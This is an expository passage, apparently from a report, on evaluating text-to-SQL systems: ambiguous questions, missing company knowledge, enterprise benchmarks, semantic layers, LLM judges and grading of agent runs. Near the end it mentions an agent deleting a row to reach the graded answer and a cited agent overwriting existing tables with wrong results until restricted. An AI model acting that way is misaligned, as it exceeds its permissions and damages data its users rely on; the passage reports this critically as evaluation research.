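One reply is that most users have an obvious reading in mind, even when another is possible. Saparina and Lapata note that people, like models, tend to settle on a default reading. If nine out of ten people who ask for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget" want the budget to apply to both genres, a system that applies it only to thrillers misinterprets most of these requests. A single gold query is then a reasonable test of whether a system interprets questions as most users intend them.

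This is a good reply for many scope and attachment ambiguities, but it needs evidence about users. Llama's strong preferences show a model's defaults, and people's may differ. Floratou and colleagues' annotations don't provide this evidence either, because annotators judged whether a question was ambiguous, not which reading they would choose. A direct test would be to have several people choose a reading independently and report how often they agree.

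The reply is much weaker for the manager's question. Someone planning a loyalty scheme wants the number of orders, and someone preparing the accounts wants revenue without refunds. Both could realistically ask the question in the same words. If users were split 40%, 35% and 25% among the three readings, even the best single gold query would match what only 40% of them meant.

### Whether the ambiguities are artificial

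A second objection, which is largely true, is that researchers planted the ambiguities in these datasets. AmbiQT and PRACTIQ alter Spider's databases, and AMBROSIA's tables, which have only three to five rows on average, were built to allow several readings of a question. A low score on these datasets shows that a system misses readings, but it doesn't measure how often real users would notice.

ARCS partly answers this objection. Hu and colleagues used five databases from BIRD and one from Spider 2.0, all with their original contents. GPT-4.1 wrote 180 candidate questions for each database, and the researchers selected realistic, ambiguous ones and revised them where necessary. The final set has 101 questions, which took an average of 2.5 hours each to annotate.

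On ARCS, the open model gpt-oss-120b wrote correct SQL for 52% of tasks when it was given the intended reading, but only 26% when it had to work out the reading with the help of a simulated user. GPT-6 Sol, also working with the simulated user, reached 51%. So ambiguity remains difficult for recent models even on unaltered databases. But ARCS can't show how common ambiguity is either, because GPT-4.1 was told to write ambiguous questions and Hu and colleagues chose databases that would support them.

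Estimates of how often questions are unintentionally ambiguous vary widely. Bhaskar and colleagues cite one study in which up to 87% of queries on a Stack Exchange database were under-specified and another that found ambiguous column names in 11% of queries. In KaggleDBQA, 41% of questions are ambiguous if one annotator's judgement is enough and roughly 3% if both must agree. Much of this range comes from differences in how ambiguity is defined, so benchmark developers who report a rate should also report how many people judged each question and how often they agreed.

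## Company knowledge missing from the question and the schema

Looking up the right company rule can remove some of the uncertainty in a question. Suppose the small company's finance handbook defines revenue as excluding refunds. This rules out gross revenue as the measure for "Who was our best customer last quarter?" The manager could still mean the customer with the most revenue after refunds or the one with the most orders, and you can't tell which from the handbook.

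In the notation used earlier to define ambiguity, the company's written rules K can narrow f(s), the set of acceptable queries:

f(s, K) ⊆ f(s)

If one query remains, it is fair to score the system against a single gold query, provided the system could consult K. If two or more remain, only the user can choose between them.

| What is unclear | What settles it |
|---|---|
| How the database marks a refund | the rows of the `orders` table |
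| Whether revenue includes refunds | the finance handbook |
| When last quarter began and ended | the company's financial calendar |
| Whether "best" means revenue or number of orders | the manager |

The correct answer can depend on the company's financial calendar. If the financial year starts on 1 February, the last full quarter before October 2026 ran from May to July. Only orders 1 and 3 fall in that period, and Acme leads Birch 500 to 300. A tester who withholds the calendar and marks "Birch" wrong is testing whether the system can guess when the financial year starts.

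External knowledge can also remove too much ambiguity. A benchmark item might come with the note "best customer means highest revenue", which makes the gold query fair but removes the choice the manager would have had to make. Companies have general rules like the one on refunds, but rarely a note for each question someone might ask.

### Why company databases are hard to test on

*Schema-Free Text-to-SQL* (Akgül, Kapahi and Muppidi, 2026) describes a production database at Amazon with thousands of tables and no schema documentation. Employees ask about approved time off, but the relevant table has a name like `f_pto_agg`. Companies also rarely declare which columns connect their tables, and they change their schemas so often that documentation soon goes out of date.

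A large warehouse may also hold several versions of one table that treat refunds differently, such as a raw copy of `orders`, a cleaned copy and a daily summary. Kerner (2026) reports in *OpenAI's new data agent skips a benchmark* that OpenAI's internal data platform has 70,000 datasets, and that the company found locating the right table could take longer than the analysis.

Old queries can partly replace the missing documentation. Akgül and colleagues processed about 500,000 of them to learn which tables analysts join and which columns they use for a given business term. Two data engineers compared the resulting SQL with that of a simpler system, which picks tables whose descriptions resemble the question. They preferred the new system on 70% of 35 test questions and the simpler one on 10%. The test was small and the competing system weak, but the idea is sensible. A query log can show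 that analysts usually leave out refunds, but not what this manager wants. It also contains the analysts' past mistakes, which a system could learn as if they were conventions.

Outsiders can seldom get such data, and even insiders may be unable to run the queries. Gwimm and Eisenach (2026), in *Beyond the Harness*, collected 5,176 production queries from a major online retailer. Most of these queries read tables that the test system had no permission to open, or depended on earlier processing that the researchers couldn't reproduce. They therefore judged the generated SQL mainly by how closely its structure resembled the original, which penalises correct queries written differently. They measured execution accuracy on only 102 queries.

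### BEAVER: questions from private warehouses

*BEAVER* (Chen, Wenz and colleagues, 2024) is a public benchmark built from private data warehouses. The first version had 93 questions, and GPT-4o and Llama 3-70B got almost none of them right. The current version has 812 tables from a university's administrative warehouse, the databases behind a research laboratory's computing cluster, and the housing software of a residential facility.

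The BEAVER team started with real SQL queries. Security rules limited them to one month of query logs and reports, which yielded 254 usable queries. Graduate students and the warehouses' own administrators then wrote a question for each query. Each question had to mention every condition in the SQL and leave no ambiguity about the result. BEAVER therefore tries to remove uncertainty about what the user wants while keeping the uncertainty that comes from missing company knowledge. It may not have fully succeeded, since Akgül and colleagues classed 95 of the 209 questions in one version as open-ended.

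To get more questions, Chen and colleagues extracted 594 recurring patterns from the real queries. GPT-5.2 filled these patterns with other tables and columns and combined them into longer queries, and the experts checked the results. This added 8,874 queries, for a total of 9,128.

One question asks for the street addresses of the buildings that two university departments use. The warehouse splits an address across several columns and stores separate street, mail and package addresses for the same building. GPT-4o omitted the condition that selects street addresses. It also searched for "Materials Science and Engineering", which the database abbreviates to "Materials Science and Eng". An agent could discover the address types and the abbreviation by looking at the rows. Other questions depend on local names, such as the "Stata building", which is building 32 in the database.

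The best score in the current version is 11.4%, from an agent called ReFoRCE with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. With GPT-5.2 it scored 10.8%, or 30.1% when the researchers also supplied hints, including the correct tables, joins, columns and domain facts. These figures are the average for ReFoRCE over seven models, without hints:

| BEAVER queries | Execution accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simple, with domain knowledge | 32.0% |
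| Complex, without domain knowledge | 7.2% |
| Complex, with domain knowledge | 5.4% |
| Real queries from the logs and reports | 8.2% |

Missing company knowledge is not the main reason for BEAVER's low scores. Complex queries that need no domain knowledge were much harder than simple queries that need it. Even with all the hints, 46.8% of 275 sampled failures were errors in the analysis itself, such as grouping rows at the wrong level.

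These results are out of date because the models tested are no longer the strongest, but newer papers have not replaced them with scores from newer models. *NIFT-SQL* (2026), from November, still cites the 10.8%. Gwimm and Eisenach reached 9.0% on 300 questions from the university warehouse, up from 6.3%, but they used Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a single attempt, and the gain was within sampling error (p = 0.12). Chen and colleagues report that 7,978 of the queries are now public and only the remaining 1,150 form a private test set. Models can train on the public queries, so future scores will also need a check for memorisation.

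### EntSQL: the same questions with and without the rules

BEAVER's questions require a system to find tables, learn local facts and write complex SQL all at once. *EntSQL* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, June 2026) isolates the effect of company knowledge by asking the same questions under three conditions. Its 1,066 questions, in Chinese and English, come from one company's finance, treasury, business management, human resources and union work. The benchmark has only 35 tables, but 96% of the questions need knowledge that is in neither the question nor the schema. For example, comparing revenue growth in two financial years can require knowing when the company starts its financial year and how it defines revenue.

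Experts at first wrote three things for each question: the gold query, short pieces of evidence with the relevant business rules, and a longer document that contains those rules among other material. The systems then received either the question and schema alone, or those plus the document, or those plus the evidence. The highest average in each condition came from Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6:

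| Gold query length | Questions | Question and schema | With document | With evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (under 200 tokens) | 148 | 27.7% | 29.1% | 33.8% |
| Medium (200–400 tokens) | 542 | 5.5% | 18.3% | 25.6% |
| Hard (over 400 tokens) | 376 | 0.3% | 7.2% | 10.4% |
| All | 1,066 | 6.8% | 15.9% | 21.4% |

On hard questions without documents, Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the eight systems, answering three of 376 correctly (0.8%).

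The increase from 6.8% to 15.9% shows how much it helps to have the rules available in the document. The increase from 15.9% to 21.4% shows roughly how much the models lose by having to find the rules there. The documents average only about 3,600 to 5,300 tokens, depending on the subject, well within what these models can read at once. The much larger gap between 21.4% and 100% must have other causes, such as applying the rules incorrectly, writing faulty SQL or failing to match the format of the gold result.

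Without the agent's tools, the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 5.9%, 11.6% and 17.6% in the three conditions. Running and revising queries added about one point when the rules were missing and about four when they were available. The smaller gain makes sense because an agent can't find a company's definition of revenue by querying a database that doesn't contain it.

Liao and colleagues also gave 212 of the questions to human experts:

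| | Question and schema | With document | With evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 6.1% | 14.6% | 20.3% |
| Human experts | 33.5% | 46.2% | 84.0% |

The experts' score of 84.0% makes it unlikely that faulty gold queries explain most of the models' failures. Their 46.2% with the document is harder to explain, since the document contains the same rules in a few pages of text. The experts may have missed some of the rules. But the annotators wrote the evidence for individual questions and knew each question's gold query, so the evidence may also show which reading of the question they chose. If so, part of the improvement comes from clarifying what the user meant, which a general company document would not do.

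The finance results also warrant caution. Finance questions make up a third of the benchmark, and the eight systems averaged 0.1% on them even when given the evidence. Sixteen of these questions have short gold queries, so complexity probably does not explain all the failures. An unstated convention about the output could cause every system to fail. But people can apparently answer many of these questions. If the experts' sample included finance questions in proportion, the experts got at least half of those in the sample right, because they made only 34 errors overall.

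### When a model ignores a rule

A system can receive the right rule and still not use it. Zhu and Choi examined 33 failures by a version of Kimi-K2.6 that they trained only on whether its results were correct. In eight (24%), the model chose a plausible reading that the external knowledge was meant to exclude. One question was what percentage of certain recipes are sodium-free. The external knowledge defines this as `sodium = 0`, but the model wrote `sodium < 5`. It probably learned this threshold elsewhere, since US labelling rules allow "sodium free" on food with less than 5 milligrams per serving.

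They then changed the training so that the model had to turn each piece of external knowledge into a requirement for the query and check the query against each requirement before answering. It lost part of its reward if it skipped either step. Afterwards, only one of 23 failures involved ignored knowledge.

The change looks promising, but the numbers are small, and an exact test of the difference between 8 of 33 and 1 of 23 gives a p-value of about 0.07. The 24% is also a share of failures, not of all questions. If the pilot used the roughly 375 questions that Zhu and Choi set aside for validation, the model ignored its instructions in a way that changed the result on only about 2% of them.

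BEAVER provides weaker evidence of the same problem. Chen and colleagues scored how well the conditions in a system's query matched those in the gold query, from 0 to 100. When ReFoRCE had the right tables, joins and columns, it scored 23.9. Adding the relevant domain facts and a breakdown of the query raised this only to 27.1. Some mismatches may be harmless, because the measure compares the text of the conditions.

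Execution accuracy can also miss queries that ignore a rule, since they may still return the gold result by luck. A tester can catch this by asking twice which customer brought in the most revenue, once with the real rule on refunds and once with a rule that includes them, on data where the two rules give different answers. A system that returns the same customer both times isn't using the rule.

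### Metrics that the company defines in advance

Companies can avoid some of these errors by writing the rules as code. A semantic layer is a collection of predefined metrics, the categories by which users can split them, and the connections between tables. The small company's layer might contain these two metrics:

| Metric | Definition |
|---|---|
| `revenue` | `SUM(amount)` over orders where `status <> 'refunded'` |
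| `order_count` | `COUNT(*)` over all orders |

The language model chooses a metric, a category such as customer, and a period. Ordinary software then writes the SQL, so the model can't leave out the filter that excludes refunds.

dbt Labs, which sells such a layer, tested it in Ganz and Perigaud (2026), *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*. They used 11 questions about an insurance database and ran each one 20 times. Three of the questions needed joins that the layer couldn't express, as dbt Labs' *LLM Semantic Layer Benchmark* notes. The company therefore had a language model build three additional tables so that the layer could answer all 11 questions, and repeated the test:

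| Model and method | Original tables | With three added tables |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, writing SQL | 64.5% | 90.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, choosing metrics | 72.7% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, writing SQL | 64.5% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, choosing metrics | 72.7% | 100.0% |

On the original tables, the semantic layer got all eight questions it covered right and the other three wrong, every time. The added tables improved the scores of the models that wrote their own SQL by 20 to 26 points. That gain was larger than the layer's remaining lead of 8 to 16 points. Much of the benefit therefore comes from better-organised data, whether or not the company uses a semantic layer.

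dbt tested its own product and built the extra tables specifically for the test questions. Repeating each question 20 times shows how consistent the answers are, but there are only 11 questions. *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt's Semantic Layer Benchmark* (Muller-Molina, 2026) later reported 220 correct answers out of 220 for a rival product that doesn't need hand-written definitions. That matches dbt's result with GPT-5.3 Codex, so the test can no longer separate the leading products.

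Ganz and Perigaud argue that the layer fails more safely, because a question outside its scope produces an error message instead of a plausible wrong number. This doesn't help when the layer covers the question but the model picks the wrong metric. Both `revenue` and `order_count` are valid metrics for answering "Who was our best customer?", and the software will calculate either one without returning an error.

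Definitions can matter more than the choice of model. Rumiantsau (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, tested three frontier models with and without a document of business definitions, and found that having the document explained essentially all of the significant variation in their results. EntSQL is a partial counterexample. Its eight systems received the same documents but scored between 8.3% and 15.9%, so some clearly used them better than others.

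### Whether a public score predicts accuracy on company data

The level of a public score predicts very little. Claude Sonnet 4.6 appears in three of the tests above, with these results:

| Test | What the model had to work with | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| EntSQL | question and schema | 5.9% |
| EntSQL | the relevant evidence as well | 17.6% |
| Online retailer, 102 queries | existing table documentation and old queries | 25.5% |
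| Online retailer, 102 queries | reference cards made from old queries | 33.3% |
| dbt Labs, 11 questions | original tables | 64.5% |
| dbt Labs, 11 questions | improved tables | 90.0% |

A buyer could not have guessed the other figures from any one of them. The figures come from different questions, scaffolds and grading as well as different databases, but these would also differ between any public benchmark and the buyer's own company.

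The retailer's figures come from Gwimm and Eisenach, whose reference cards contain typical joins, filters and SQL fragments for each table. These figures are the closest thing here to an internal company evaluation, but they don't show how well the system would answer employees. A language model wrote the questions from the SQL, so they may be clearer than a manager's. And with only 102 queries, the improvement from 25.5% to 33.3% could be due to chance.

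Rankings might transfer even if the scores don't. Akbaş, Nehrozoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Enterprise Text-to-SQL*, tested this with four methods and one older open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B:

| Method | Spider | BIRD | BEAVER with table hints | BEAVER without hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIL-SQL | 78.7% | 50.7% | 10.5% | 5.0% |
| MAC-SQL | 74.0% | 53.5% | 12.7% | 3.7% |

MAC-SQL was the best of the four on BIRD and the worst on BEAVER without hints. That last place is weak evidence, since the difference between 5.0% and 3.7% is only eight of 621 questions. But a company that chose MAC-SQL for its lead on BIRD would have had no evidence that it would lead on BEAVER.

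OpenAI launched a data agent for companies in September 2026 without publishing any accuracy figure. According to OpenAI's *Now everyone can put data to work* (2026), the agent uses a company's own metric definitions, drawn from semantic layers and dashboards, and nearly all of OpenAI's product team analyse data with such agents. This widespread use doesn't show that the answers are correct. An OpenAI manager told Kerner that the company compares the agent's results with those of its internal data tools, but gave no number. Buyers could have used a published score to compare products on the same questions, but would have learned little from it about accuracy on their own data.

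Buyers therefore need a test on their own data. BEAVER compared four methods on real queries and on queries that experts and GPT-5.2 had assembled from the same organisations' query patterns, and the methods ranked in the same order on both. This suggests that a company with few suitable questions could expand its set in the same way, as long as people who know the data check the results. The test would need several hundred questions, because even with 400, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about five points in either direction. It should also give the agent the same documents and definitions that it will have in use, because on EntSQL the choice of what to provide was enough to change the best score from 6.8% to 15.9%.

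## Grading when several answers are acceptable

A company that tests an agent on its own data still has to decide which answers to accept. If order 7 (Cole's late purchase for 200) is already in the table and no handbook defines revenue, the answer to "Who was our best customer last quarter?" is Acme by gross revenue, Cole by revenue after refunds and Birch by number of orders. Grading against a single gold query would mark two of these answers wrong.

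When a question has several acceptable answers, an evaluator can accept several gold queries, have a language model grade the answer, compare two answers with each other, or grade without a reference. Each method removes some grading errors and introduces others.

### Several gold queries

With several gold queries, a system passes if its result matches any of theirs:

score = max(1(V₁, V̂), …, 1(Vₘ, V̂))

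where V₁ to Vₘ are the results of the m gold queries and V̂ is the result of the system's query. AMBROSIA's full-coverage measure requires a system to find every reading, but here one is enough, so all three readings of the manager's question pass.

Any query that returns one customer's name also passes, because the company has only three customers and each is the best by some reading. A query that picks the customer with the most recent order returns Cole and passes, although hardly anyone would call that the best customer. On the original six orders, the same query also returns Cole but fails, because the gold queries return only Acme and Birch there. Testing on both tables would catch the mistake, and the evaluator could also require the system to match the same gold query on both. Adding gold queries reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and a query based on a reading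 the annotators forgot still fails.

*Text-to-SQL for Enterprise Data Analytics* (Chen, Bundele and colleagues, 2025) tests an internal LinkedIn chatbot on 133 questions supplied by experts from ten product areas. Of these questions, 60% have more than one accepted gold query. Chen and colleagues explain that a question can often be answered from equivalent tables or columns. The 60% therefore mostly reflects different ways to write a query for the same interpretation, and isn't a measure of how many questions are ambiguous.

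At LinkedIn, experts and an LLM judge (a language model that grades answers) compared each of the chatbot's queries with the gold queries and rated it from 1 to 5. The team didn't score the chatbot by comparing query results, because that would reject other valid output formats and treat a nearly correct query like a useless one. The experts gave 53% of 124 answers a 4 or 5, which the team describes as correct or close to correct. But the rubric allows a 4 for a query with the wrong date filter, so a query that ranked the small company's customers over the wrong quarter could get a 4 and still return the wrong customer. That is acceptable if users check and edit the SQL, but not if a manager sees only the answer.

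### An LLM judge with a reference

Early LLM judges for SQL did worse than execution accuracy, according to Kim, Taeyang and colleagues (2025), in *FLEX*, because they lacked context and used unsuitable criteria. FLEX gives the judge the question, the schema, both queries and both results. It reached a Cohen's κ of 0.87 with human experts on Spider and BIRD. This statistic measures agreement beyond chance:

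κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of answers on which two graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each accepts an answer. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

Serrao, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *BADGER*, tested judges on company data. Three senior data practitioners at the analytics firm Merkle labelled an agent's answers to 150 questions from clients in finance and retail. They were unanimous on 82% of them. The published rates imply that the majority accepted 92 answers and rejected 58, which gives these counts:

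| Grader | Good answers accepted (of 92) | Wrong answers accepted (of 58) | Agent's score | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 92 | 0 | 61% | – |
| BIRD-style result matching | 50 | 6 | 37% | 0.40 |
| LLM judge | 91 | 24 | 77% | 0.62 |
| Hybrid | 75 | 4 | 53% | 0.72 |

Result matching rejected 42 acceptable answers. Serrao and colleagues cite renamed columns and rounded figures as typical causes. The LLM judge rejected only one acceptable answer but accepted 41% of the wrong ones, so it overstated the agent's accuracy by about 15 percentage points.

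The hybrid, BADGER's own method, uses a language model only to line up the two results. The model works out which columns correspond, so `revenue` can match `total_revenue`. It also determines which column identifies each row and how much rounding to allow. An ordinary program then compares the cells. Unless the model recommends another tolerance, numbers within 1% of each other count as equal, so 694 would match Birch's 700.

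The hybrid made the fewest errors, but its lead over the plain LLM judge is not statistically significant (p = 0.245). Merkle built the method and supplied the annotators, and its data is private, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

The hybrid doesn't help with the manager's question. If the gold query returns Cole, the program compares "Acme" with "Cole" and rejects the gross-revenue answer, because it allows differences in format but not in meaning. A plain LLM judge can accept all three readings if its instructions allow any reasonable reading, but it should reject two of them if its instructions require equivalence with the gold query. Merkle's annotators also saw the gold query, so their labels may partly reflect its interpretation of the question, and high agreement with them is not evidence that a judge handles ambiguity well.

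### Comparing two queries blind

In a blind pairwise comparison, the judge chooses the better of two queries without knowing where either came from. Akgül and colleagues, whose system learns from old queries instead of documentation, gave an LLM judge the question, both queries, their results and a description of the tables. The judge rated each query's use of the schema, filters, joins and result, then chose one query, both or neither.

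If the judge compares queries for two of the three readings of "best customer", it can answer "both". But it might instead prefer the query that subtracts refunds from revenue because that query looks more careful, and the gross-revenue query would lose even though it isn't wrong. This method avoids falsely marking queries "incorrect", but it produces a ranking with no pass mark.

Akgül and colleagues used it to compare their system's SQL with the gold queries for 209 BEAVER questions. A language model had classed 95 of the questions as open-ended and 114 as deterministic (having essentially one correct query). In a separate test, the judge scored each query on its own from 0 to 10.

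| | Deterministic | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, gold SQL | 8.50 | 8.85 |
| Average score, generated SQL | 7.55 | 9.00 |
| Judge preferred gold | 64.9% | 61.1% |
| Judge preferred generated | 26.3% | 28.4% |
| Both adequate | 3.5% | 7.4% |

On open-ended questions, the generated SQL has the higher average score, but the gold SQL wins most of the pairings. This is possible because the average also depends on how large each win is. For example, if gold won its 58 pairings by one point each and the generated queries won their 27 by about 2.7 points each, the generated queries would finish 0.15 points ahead on average. A few gold queries that failed to run could produce margins of that size.

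The two tests also use different criteria. The 10-point scale gives two points for a query that runs, two for relevant tables, three for the right fields, two for a useful result and one for a reasonable interpretation. Unlike the pairwise rubric, it has no separate item for filters. A query that ranks customers over the wrong quarter could therefore still get seven points for running and using relevant tables and the right fields. Average scores are also around 9, which leaves little room for better queries to score higher than good ones.

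Such rubrics can be generous. For example, one question was about the instructors on a mailing list called "keeper-zephyr". The system treated the name as a department and left three requested columns empty. It still scored 5 on a similar 10-point rubric, mostly because the query ran and used tables that exist.

Akgül and colleagues conclude that their SQL matches or exceeds the quality of the gold SQL on open-ended questions. The evidence shows only that an LLM judge finds most of these queries reasonable when it sees them alone. When the judge had to choose between the generated and gold queries, it preferred gold about twice as often, and a split this uneven would occur by chance only about once in 1,000 times. The paper also reports that the generated SQL was adequate or better in 46% of open-ended cases, but the wins and ties in its table add up to 35.8%. The judge preferred gold in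 61.1% of cases, but this doesn't mean that the generated query was wrong each time.

The judge's reliability is also uncertain. In the test at Amazon, it agreed with two data engineers on 83% of the questions where they had a clear preference. But the engineers preferred the new system seven times as often as the simpler one, so a judge that always chose the new system would have agreed with them 87.5% of the time. The test also compared only the output of two automated systems, so the 83% doesn't show how well the judge compares generated SQL with human-written SQL.

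### Grading live questions

Employees don't supply a gold query with each question they ask an agent. *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (Arif and Singh, 2026) therefore presents STEF, a framework that grades SQL without a gold query, the schema or the data. It uses only the user's question, the agent's reformulation of it, the SQL and optional company rules.

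A language model lists the outputs, calculations, filters and groupings that the question calls for, lists those in the SQL, and compares them. It then gives a verdict and its confidence in that verdict. The score out of 100 is

Φ = 10 · (F + C + L) · Γ

where F is 0 to 5 points for the filters, C is 0 to 5 points for the verdict, and L restores a point if the query has an extra filter that company rules allow. The multiplier Γ is 1 if the model's confidence is at least 0.85, 0.8 if it is at least 0.65, and 0.5 below that.

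If the agent rewrites the manager's question as "Which customer had the highest gross revenue from July to September 2026?" and writes matching SQL, STEF can give it 100. An agent that chose either of the other readings could get 100 the same way, so STEF doesn't penalise a defensible reading. But it may not penalise an indefensible one either, because the reformulation can contain the same misunderstanding as the SQL. Arif and Singh list checking the reformulation among their contributions, but the score has no term for it.

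The formula also, oddly, gives a query a higher score when the model is more certain that the query is wrong. A query with perfect filters and the verdict "Incorrect" scores 50 if the model is confident and 25 if it is unsure. Arif and Singh report average scores of 82.1 to 91.3 for three agents but not how often the grading agrees with people's judgments, so these averages can't be read as accuracy.

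Shukla, Banerjee and Panda (2026) point out in *TraceSQL* that such verdicts can also be hard to trace. They instead train a small model on 67 explicit features, including the question's ambiguity and its consistency with the schema and the SQL, so a developer can inspect the evidence behind a prediction.

### Back-translation and invented test data

Alrashed and colleagues at Google tested a pair of more demanding ways to check a query without a reference. In one, a round-trip critique, a language model translates the SQL back into a question without seeing the original. A second call to the model rates how well the two questions match on a scale from 1 to 5, and the query passes if it scores at least 4. If the user asked which customer brought in the most revenue excluding refunds, but the SQL counts orders, the back-translation will probably be "Which customer placed the most orders?",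 which exposes the error.

In synthetic execution, the model generates a very small database and the correct answer to the question for that database, in either order. The evaluator runs the SQL on the database and compares the result with that answer. For the question about revenue without refunds, the model might generate one customer with a single order for 500 and another with two orders for 100 each, and give the first customer as the correct answer. A query that counts orders returns the second customer and fails. The method relies on the assumption that generating a small table with an obvious answer is easier than writing correct SQL.

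A round-trip critique can accept all three readings of the manager's question if the comparison allows for a more precise wording. Synthetic execution needs one expected answer, so the model has to choose a reading. If it chooses gross revenue, it may reject the other two, which is the same problem as grading against a single gold query, except that the annotator is a language model.

Alrashed and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check queries for Spider, BIRD and KaggleDBQA, and labeled each query "correct" or "wrong" by execution accuracy. They compared their methods with a direct critique, in which the model reads the question and the SQL and judges whether the SQL is correct.

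| Check | Wrong queries accepted | Correct queries rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Direct critique | 77.5% | 6.2% |
| Round-trip critique | 65.8% | 15.8% |
| Synthetic execution | 59.5% | 16.9% |
| All three must accept | 36.4% | 32.6% |

The headline result, 64% of errors flagged, comes from the last row. It requires all three checks, which together also reject almost a third of the queries labelled correct. Synthetic execution alone flags about 40% of errors.

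Some of these rejections were justified, because the gold query itself was wrong. Synthetic execution rejected 1,067 gold queries, and Alrashed and colleagues examined 90 of them by hand. They found wrong SQL in 46.7% and an ambiguous question in 21.1%. From this they claim that over two-thirds of apparent failures come from flawed labels. The claim is too broad, because they sampled only gold queries that their own method had rejected, not a random selection of the system's failures. They also drew equal samples from groups of very different sizes. After adjusting for this, they estimate that 674 of the 1,067 items (63%) are faulty, with a 99% confidence interval from 359 to 910.

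Among gold queries that synthetic execution rejected, 43 of 45 were faulty when it accepted the system's query, compared with 20 of 45 when it rejected both. Some of the remaining rejections came from poor test data, such as an invented table of superheroes that recorded missing heights as −1, which distorted the average. After adjusting for faulty labels, Alrashed and colleagues estimate that synthetic execution wrongly rejects about 4% of correct queries and accepts about 41% of wrong ones.

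### Abstaining when a check fails

A deployed system can use these checks to decide whether to answer at all. If it treats a rejection as a sign of low confidence and abstains, two numbers describe the result:

coverage = questions answered / all questions

selective accuracy = correct answers / questions answered

Without checks, the system that Alrashed and colleagues tested answered every question and was right 73.0% of the time. When it answered only if all three checks accepted the query, accuracy rose to 83.1% and coverage fell to 59.2%. For 1,000 questions, that means:

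| | Correct answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 730 | 270 | 0 |
| Answers if all three checks accept | 492 | 100 | 408 |

The checks withhold 170 wrong answers and 238 correct ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If each correct answer is worth one point, each wrong answer costs X points and an abstention counts as zero, the two policies are equal when

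730 − 270X = 492 − 100X

which gives X = 1.4. Abstaining pays if a wrong answer costs more than that. A finance team preparing its accounts would probably put the cost much higher, while an analyst who checks every query might put it lower. Time matters as well, since the round-trip critique and synthetic execution together take over 90 seconds.

Giving no answer is a poor response to the manager's question, because the database can answer it once someone defines "best". Alrashed and colleagues suggest that systems treat ambiguous questions differently from unanswerable ones, either by returning a result for each plausible reading or by asking the user which one they meant.

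### Lenient judges and strict references

The main objection to LLM judges is that they reward queries for looking right. Merkle's data supports this, since 24 of the judge's 25 errors favoured the agent. A judge may also miss the same kinds of errors that the system it grades tends to make. LinkedIn's automated ratings came from the same version of GPT-4o that wrote the queries. If a model omits `DISTINCT` when it counts customers, it may well miss the omission when it grades. In *DPC*, Li, Hei and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that language models can't evaluate their own SQL unless some check runs it.

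Alrashed and colleagues reply that a fresh copy of the model, which hasn't seen how the query was written, can act as an independent judge. The copy isn't influenced by the earlier reasoning, but it has the same training. The type of check also seems to matter in their results. If the direct critique and the round-trip critique erred independently, 51% of wrong queries would pass both (0.775 × 0.658). Instead, 60.3% do, so the two checks tend to miss the same errors, though some of the queries that pass both may be correct but mislabeled. For the direct critique and synthetic execution, 46.3% of wrong queries pass both, close to the 46.1% expected if the checks erred independently. Running the query on invented data therefore seems to catch errors that another reading of the SQL would miss.

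Defenders of lenient grading can answer that grading against a strict reference produces more errors. On Merkle's data, result matching misjudged 48 of the 150 answers, while the LLM judge misjudged 25. Klopfenstein and colleagues also traced many of the mismatches they found to faulty gold queries and ambiguous questions.

This is a good argument against using a single gold query for open-ended questions, but it doesn't justify trusting a judge's raw score. Comparing results while allowing for differences in format is safer when a question has one clear reading, because it accepted only 4 of Merkle's 58 wrong answers. When several readings are reasonable, a judge or several gold queries will reject fewer good answers, but testers then need to measure how many wrong ones these methods accept.

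They can do this by having people grade a random sample of the answers. If the judge accepts a share s of the good answers in the sample and a share a of the wrong ones, and it accepts a share r of all answers, the estimated true accuracy is

p = (r − a) / (s − a)

With the rates from Merkle's test (s = 0.989 and a = 0.414), a judge's score of 85% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 76%. The correction assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same, but a stronger agent is likely to make subtler mistakes that the judge accepts more often. Testers therefore need a new human-graded sample for each agent they compare. The graders should write down which readings they would accept before they see the gold query, so that the annotators' choice doesn't influence them.

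## Testing an agent's whole run instead of one query

Gold queries and LLM judges grade what a system returns. For an agent, that is only the end of a run:

run = (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, a_T, o_T, y)

where aₜ is the agent's action at step t, oₜ is what the database or another tool sends back, T is the number of steps and y is the final answer. Execution accuracy depends only on y.

Here is a possible run for "Who was our best customer last quarter?" on the original six orders.

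| Step | Action | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | fetch the schema | one table, `orders`, with five columns |
| 2 | total `amount` by `customer_name` for the quarter | error: no such column |
| 3 | repeat the query with `customer` | Acme 900, Birch 700, Cole 600 |
| 4 | list Acme's orders to check the total | order 1, paid, 500; order 2, refunded, 400 |
| 5 | list the values of `status` | paid, refunded |
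| 6 | total again without refunded orders | Birch 700, Cole 600, Acme 500 |
| 7 | stop and answer | "Birch" |

After step 3, the agent could have returned Acme. It changes its measure of revenue because of the refunded order in step 4, but it is still guessing what the manager means by "best".

### What the final answer leaves out

If the gold result is Birch, this run scores 1. A run that counts orders with a single query and never looks at the `status` column also scores 1. An agent with permission to change the database could delete order 2, total the rest and still score 1. JetBrains' *#1 on Spider 2.0–DBT Benchmark* (2026) describes an agent that did similar damage, sometimes overwriting existing tables with incorrect results until its developers restricted what it could edit.

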